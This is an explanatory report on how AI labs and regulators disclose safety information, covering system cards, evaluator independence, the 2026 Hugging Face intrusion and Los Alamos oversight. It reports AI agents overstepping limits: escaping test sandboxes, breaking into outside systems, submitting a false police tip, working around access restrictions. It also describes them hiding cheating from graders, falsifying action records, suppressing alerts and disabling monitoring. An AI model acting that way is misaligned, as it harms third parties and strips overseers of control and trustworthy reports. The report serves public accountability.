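Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 is more than 200 pages long and covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help a researcher or an attacker. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reader's review, explains that Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without the classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's system cards cover coding and scientific ability, dangerous abilities, alignment and the model's welfare.

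OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities against the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework. The alignment section includes a honeypot test, which is a staged opportunity for the model to misbehave. OpenAI also reports remaining failures, signs that the model can tell when it is being tested, and the limits of its monitoring.

Outside organisations contribute to some of the tests. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026), for the previous version of Claude, credits the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to a virology test.

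Neither company publishes the size of its models or a list of the works they were trained on. For information about training data, readers must rely on the short summaries that California and the EU require. A system card normally describes only the model it accompanies, so the more powerful models that employees use internally usually have no card.

### Which claims an outsider can check

In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model, when working as an agent, handles harmful requests, such as for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with access to both models could write a hundred such requests, send them to each and count the bad answers. The numbers would differ from OpenAI's, because some of its test requests came from real use of its products, which outsiders can't see. But a large difference between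 the models should show up in both sets of results.

Other claims depend on records that only OpenAI has. On 9 September the company revised the card, partly to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal training records to confirm that the tests came after training. The card also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI finds this by reading the model's full written reasoning, which the company does not show to users.

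In the same revision, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", an important caution that was missing from the card for its first six days. Anthropic revised its June card after two days, mostly to fix small errors, though it also noted that the original had described an initial version of its safeguards on AI development. Both companies list their changes at the front of the card, so readers can at least see that the text has changed.

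### Late and missing cards

Labs have sometimes published a card weeks after the model, or not at all.

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google considered the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own system card. Exempting models that are not at the frontier may be reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 qualified for the exemption.

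California's SB 53 has since required labs to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, so a six-week delay like xAI's could now lead to a fine. But most of a 200-page card remains voluntary, including results on honesty, on harmful requests that could not lead to a catastrophe, and on whether the model recognises when it is being tested. A lab could probably cut its next card to a few pages and still comply.

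### Measuring what labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a flagship model and their practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclose nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks.

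The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the average would be about 49. But some companies did become less open. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 after it released Llama 4 without a technical report.

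For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic. Some of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore come from how much effort each put into its submission. The models scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well out of date.

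The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers conduct as well as disclosure. Reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so a lab might object to its choice of indicators. Eight companies appear in both indices:

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, 2026: overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
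|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- | D |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B- | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D | F |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | F | D | F |

The two indices need to be read separately because a lab like China's DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models but little about their safety. Even the companies that share the most information get poor grades for existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Since the safety index's previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+. OpenAI leads in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer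 2026* (2026).

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. The grades only partly support this, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades from winter. The clearest evidence of erosion is that the labs weakened their earlier promises to pause development.

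### Anthropic's report on its own models

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of things that Claude had done on other organisations' websites and servers. It put them into four groups:

1. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
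3. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
4. It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool with which it fetches web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

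One of the forms was on a police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

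Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it and two days before publishing the report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, 2026). They had a good case, because although the spam filter prevented any harm, Anthropic did not control it, and a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

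Anthropic did not name the organisations involved because they had asked it not to and because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement, which CBS News quoted on the day of the report (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Anthropic judged that all the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Readers can ask the Philadelphia police whether they agree, but can't check with the organisations that remain unnamed.

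### The case for voluntary reports

Probably no other channel would have produced this report. Nobody was hurt, so California's SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to tell the state about the false tip. An investor would hardly have considered one spam message material, and a plaintiff would have needed to know that it existed. Anthropic published the report two and a half weeks before its prospectus, when it had reasons to avoid embarrassing news. (It also had reasons to get such news out before buyers could accuse it of hiding something.)

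Voluntary reports also have the best technical detail. A system card can have dozens of pages on the tests behind a one-sentence warning in a prospectus. Researchers at other labs can use those details to look for the same faults in their own models. Lawyers and legislators rarely know enough to request that material by name.

System cards can be selective, because the lab chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them. A 200-page card on a released model may leave readers feeling well informed about the company even if its riskiest work involves a different model. A lab that publishes its failures may also look worse than one that publishes nothing, which gives its rivals a reason to withhold theirs. The best remedy for selective reporting is to let outsiders examine the evidence, and Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 is a good argument for doing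 so.

In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for the research organisation METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found before METR had read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

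### How outside evaluators get access

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many people question the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Evaluators have no general right of access in the United States, so they have to negotiate with the lab over what they may see, for how long, and what they may publish.

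The lab usually has more control than the evaluator over what is examined. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine. METR discloses this limit on the opening pages of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

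Labs commonly check a draft for trade secrets and security risks before the evaluator publishes it, which lets them delay the report or remove parts of it. METR addresses this by stating at the top of its report that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether a removed passage would change the result. Every evaluator could add such a statement with almost no effort.

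Funders can influence an evaluator even without editorial control. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, refuses funding that comes with such control. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. It received nothing directly from either company and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. An evaluator that gets more than a third of its income from the staff of two labs would find it hard to antagonize both, though employees who donate may well want it to be strict.

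Transluce wrote its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs at a lab, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also can't address an evaluator's fear that a lab will deny it further access after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured", but these gaps show only that a biased evaluator could meet the standard. A waiting period would easily close the gaps concerning jobs. The fear of losing access is much harder to remove while labs can choose who tests them.

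A government evaluator depends less on a lab's money. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute admitted that it had deliberately given the model internet access, and reported that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out eleven weeks later, on 23 October, alongside another independent report. A month after the institute's report, Anthropic reportedly refused to submit its latest model for testing in Britain. No public evidence links the two events, but the refusal shows that even a state's evaluator may need the lab's consent.

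GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends deeper access, with evaluators working inside the lab and having much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. They would examine how the lab monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. The chief executives of frontier labs have already committed to hosting such assessments. GovAI wants them to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. This would give outsiders regular news of unreleased models, which system cards rarely provide. It would also bring evaluators into daily contact with the people they assess, so rules on evaluators' future jobs would matter even more. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's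 approach to evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

### Testing without an invitation

Once a lab sells access to a model, outsiders can test it without negotiating access. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 sets of tests and included reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's staff write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result, so a lab can't omit a bad one.

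One set of tests measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

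OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer could hardly have made this comparison from system cards, because each lab designs its own tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems plausible, although a model might cheat less when it detects that the stakes are high.

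Gray Swan also measures how well safeguards stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. This is only a rough illustration of why small percentages matter, because real attempts are not independent and a lab may ban a user who keeps trying.

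Gray Swan can't test unreleased models, and it can't read a released model's training records or the lab's internal logs. It keeps its test questions private so that labs can't train on them, so outsiders have to trust its scoring. It also has business ties to the industry, such as Anthropic's use of a Gray Swan test in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. But Gray Swan doesn't need a lab's permission to test the lab's next public model, which removes the pressure that Bak-Coleman worries about most.

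### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to have outside auditors. They are to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it knows the standards it will be audited against. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

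It is unclear whether the public will see what the auditors find. Neither deadline is for publishing anything. In a similar case in August, the administration announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but did not release the text (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). If the findings go only to the company and the White House, outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place.

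Financial auditors are in the same awkward position, since the companies they examine pay them. But securities law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and investors can sue the auditor over a bad one. The accord's auditors would be more useful to the public if each published at least a short opinion stating the scope of the audit and any disagreement with management. Without such a rule, a serious finding might still become public, because all of the six companies except OpenAI belong to groups with listed shares and may have to tell investors about the finding if it is material.

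## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, followed through every channel

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how good the models were at hacking, so it tested them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. It meant to keep the agents in the test off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions, shared what they had learned and attacked Hugging Face together. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

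Nobody was hurt, but Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The intrusion is useful for comparing channels because the victim, the lab, journalists, outside evaluators, legislators and regulators all had a chance to disclose something about it.

### Who knew what in July

Most of the dates inside the company come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August.

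| Date | What happened | When the public learned of it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start to reach the internet and leave each other messages; an OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month | August, from OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, but miss the wider problem | August, from OpenAI |
| 8–13 July | Agents start communicating again and break into Hugging Face | 16 July in outline, from Hugging Face |
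| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | August, from OpenAI |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and the public | 21 July, from OpenAI |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public report of the attack. The company had determined from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system was responsible, and had informed the police, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. A victim can often reconstruct what an intruder did on its machines, but finding out who sent the intruder is much harder.

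OpenAI also did not know that its own models were to blame when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, much faster than Musk's lawsuit, which took years. But its admission was probably less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face had already told the public and the police, and investigators might well have eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. A lab is under much less pressure to disclose an attack if the victim never notices it or keeps quiet.

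The less flattering details came out more slowly. On 24 July Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. State attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relied on that article in a letter to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the delay a month later. On 5 August its staff said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the trouble had begun in May. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI added that in late May one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize this was happening. It conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

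### Disclosures by other labs, and a website in Germany

The day before its admission, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to KQED. Within days of the admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching old test transcripts and might not have known about them otherwise. OpenAI's admission probably prompted its rivals to look, or at least made it less embarrassing to report what they found. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed nothing similar when KQED covered the story in July, though they may have had similar incidents.

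Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. If OpenAI knew about the hijacking in May, announcing it then might have led someone to ask about its test environments before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Why California got no incident report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was physically hurt, and the damage was almost certainly far below $1 billion.

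The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, does not require a victim, and the state's answer is more open to question here. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out that kind of deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking. KQED describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR later found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

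OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff, that they falsified records only in small experiments, and that none of this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The last argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the falsified records. His office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

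A report would have made little difference to the public. OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after its public disclosure, to file it, and the state would have kept it confidential. It might have contained details that OpenAI was not yet ready to publish, such as what its staff had seen in May, but SB 53 requires only a short description.

### The changes OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it would probably not cover the false tip that Anthropic's model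 sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not have to get past any security to send it.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI's proposal, as reported, instead covered monitoring and security, and a lab could meet both requirements without telling the public anything.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks the new rules may be necessary, but worries that they would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which could not afford the monitoring as easily. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier about the cost of regulation to young companies. Kimura's worry is reasonable, but lawmakers could limit the new duties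 to companies with large revenues, as they did with most of SB 53.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

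On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without a test like this, readers would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

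OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to an important internal system on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, the instructions they received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them to misbehave. The investigators agreed not to examine:

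- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
- how well OpenAI investigated, and whether its planned changes were any good

The dates, which matter as much as this list, begin a month after an OpenAI team saw the first signs of trouble and end six days before the alert that led the company to its own agents. The investigators could therefore learn a great deal about the models but hardly anything about the managers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI praised their work but told Mission Local that it did not really cover "OpenAI's organizational failures".

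Within those limits, they established that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing. Many people, including Hugging Face, had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce them. Some agents recognised that attacking another company went beyond their task but joined in anyway.

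This correction matters for safety because the agents stole answers and also tried to hide the cheating from whoever graded the test. Agents disguised actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small trials.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says the agents made errors that took it some time to catch, and that it probably missed others.

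METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Most evaluators who depend on invitations probably feel the same pressure, though few disclose it.

OpenAI's own account was weaker evidence. Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text and omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's technical report, published on 29 July, is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

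### Letters and subpoenas

Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A company can ignore a letter from a member of Congress. A committee can subpoena the records, but generally only with the support of its chair or a majority of its members.

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas without a committee's approval, but they also began with a letter. Fifteen states joined the 4 August letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although the model was for internal use only. The states seem to have known little more at this point than newspapers had reported.

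Alabama followed with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in early September. Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI because he had cleared its restructuring the year before in return for binding commitments. One required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta's office served its own subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

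### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Both are much older and broader than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

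One figure in the complaint is new. According to Bonta, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, the public has heard about at most a third of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI and the attorney general's office can tell.

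Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, as reported in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This description comes from OpenAI's opponent, and OpenAI may have had legitimate objections to some requests.

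OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical report and the independent report, the company's stronger safeguards, and its new system for finding and disclosing such behaviour. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the reply as reported, Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80.

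OpenAI's own report supports part of the claim about warning signs, since staff saw some of the agents' behaviour in May. It does not show that anyone understood how serious this was and carried on regardless. A court would have to decide whether anyone did, and it has not yet made any rulings.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, along with the profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them. If the case proceeds despite OpenAI's objections, the state's lawyers can question engineers under oath about May and early July, which METR could not do. But OpenAI could settle first, and a protective order might keep much of the evidence secret.

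### What the AI Office did

OpenAI also told the European Commission's AI Office about the intrusion, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Herbosch argues that the EU AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act twelve days after OpenAI made its admission. It has since sent formal questions, and Constantin reports that one was whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. By early December the Office had not announced a formal case.

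OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

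### Where the facts came from

Most of what the public knows came from people whom no law required to publish it. Hugging Face revealed the attack, and OpenAI revealed whose models were responsible and when its staff first saw signs of trouble. The investigators OpenAI invited explained why the agents carried out the attack and found the disguised actions. Journalists reported the week's delay long before OpenAI confirmed it, and they also revealed the German website. Legal pressure has so far produced one important public fact, the figure of more than 80 incidents, and OpenAI may have given that number in conversation before any subpoena arrived. SB 53 produced nothing, and neither did securities law, because OpenAI has no listed shares.

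Almost all of this depended on Hugging Face detecting the attack and disclosing it. Without that disclosure, OpenAI might still have found its agents through the alert of 19 July, but it would have had less reason to connect them with another company and less pressure to tell anyone.

Outsiders still can't tell who at OpenAI heard about the team's observations in May, or why the company resumed testing after the outage in July without discovering what that team had seen. No independent investigator has published an account of how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. Other companies may also have been targets. METR left some of OpenAI's search terms out of its report because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident, though that doesn't prove that agents broke into those services.

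A later discovery might matter more under SB 53 than the intrusion. Boone reports that OpenAI said in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If this met the law's definition of a model deceiving its developer, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state, though whether it did is confidential.

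## Two state-backed laboratories: Los Alamos and Switzerland's Apertus project

No government is known to own a lab whose models match OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so the best guide to what such a lab would disclose is how public bodies handle their existing secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the United States and makes plutonium parts for them. Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, along with nearly everything needed to rebuild it.

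### What Los Alamos makes public

The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and pays a contractor to run it. The department's nuclear weapons branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), supervises the contractor. Anyone can read the department's annual budget request to Congress and at least a summary of the yearly review in which NNSA grades the contractor and sets part of its fee. A reader can learn from these documents that the department wants more money for plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, but not how a new warhead works. Weapon designs and much of the research behind them are classified.

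The public learns far more about the danger to workers and neighbours. *Documents Added To LANL Electronic Public Reading Room* (Clark, 2026) describes an online collection of documents about cleaning up old contamination, which the lab's cleanup contractor has to post. New Mexico regulates hazardous waste at the site and can make its own public statements. In December 2026 the state called 2,600 drums of radioactive waste there a significant risk (Associated Press, *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose*, 2026). It also moved to revoke a permit for the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste. Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined staff cuts at NNSA in *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October, and found that the agency had its largest workload since the Cold War.

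The most detailed regular reports come from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent body that Congress created in 1988. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight of the U.S. Nuclear* (2026) says that the government shielded its weapons plants from outside oversight during the Cold War, and that workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. Congress created the board after revelations of reckless operations and pressure from citizens and workers.

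The board has 14 resident inspectors at the weapons sites and produced 249 of their weekly reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to DNFSB (2026). Each is about a page long. The board cannot cite the department for a violation, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* explains, but it can make public recommendations that the department must answer publicly. The department can reject them, as it did with a 2019 recommendation about the safety of its tritium plant at Savannah River.

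### A fire on 15 June 2026

On a Monday in June, workers in the plutonium building at Los Alamos were testing how to heat-treat a resin used to recover americium, a radioactive metal. The test resin, which had no nuclear material on it, was in a furnace inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The workers left the furnace running unattended, as their permit allowed. When they returned, they noticed an odd smell, then saw smoke and flames. They shut down the furnace and set off the alarm, and staff evacuated in an orderly way. The fire went out by itself without hurting anyone or spreading contamination.

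One of the board's inspectors was on site and watched the response from the command post. The account comes from DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending 19 June. The inspectors wrote that the cause of the resin fire was not yet known, and that the programmed temperature should have been well below the resin's ignition point. They also recorded two smaller problems. Staff had found a small amount of nuclear material in non-standard containers that had been outside a glovebox for several years, and a crew sent to replace valves on the firefighting water supply lacked some of the fittings.

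In the next week's report, the inspectors counted four preventable glovebox fires since January 2023. Most gloveboxes in the building have no automatic fire suppression, although the department's standards call for it. Around 2017, managers approved a substitute: specialists would study the fire hazards of each activity and recommend other precautions. DNFSB found that in three of the four cases, including the June fire, the work had changed and nobody had studied the new hazards. The inspectors had also gone to the glovebox involved in the June fire and questioned the workers who discovered it.

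The first report is dated four days after the fire, but the board's website lists it under July. The trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor covered the fire on 5 July in *Los Alamos investigating furnace glovebox fire inside plutonium facility* (2026), so the public probably learned of it 16 to 20 days after it happened. An electromagnet overheated on 6 January, and that news took about as long to come out. On 28 January, Mencinger (2026) reported in *Workers contaminated at Los Alamos National Laboratory as glovebox window removed* that workers had seen smoke rising from a glovebox and that the fire department had come. A lab spokesperson said about 250 people had left that wing of the building.

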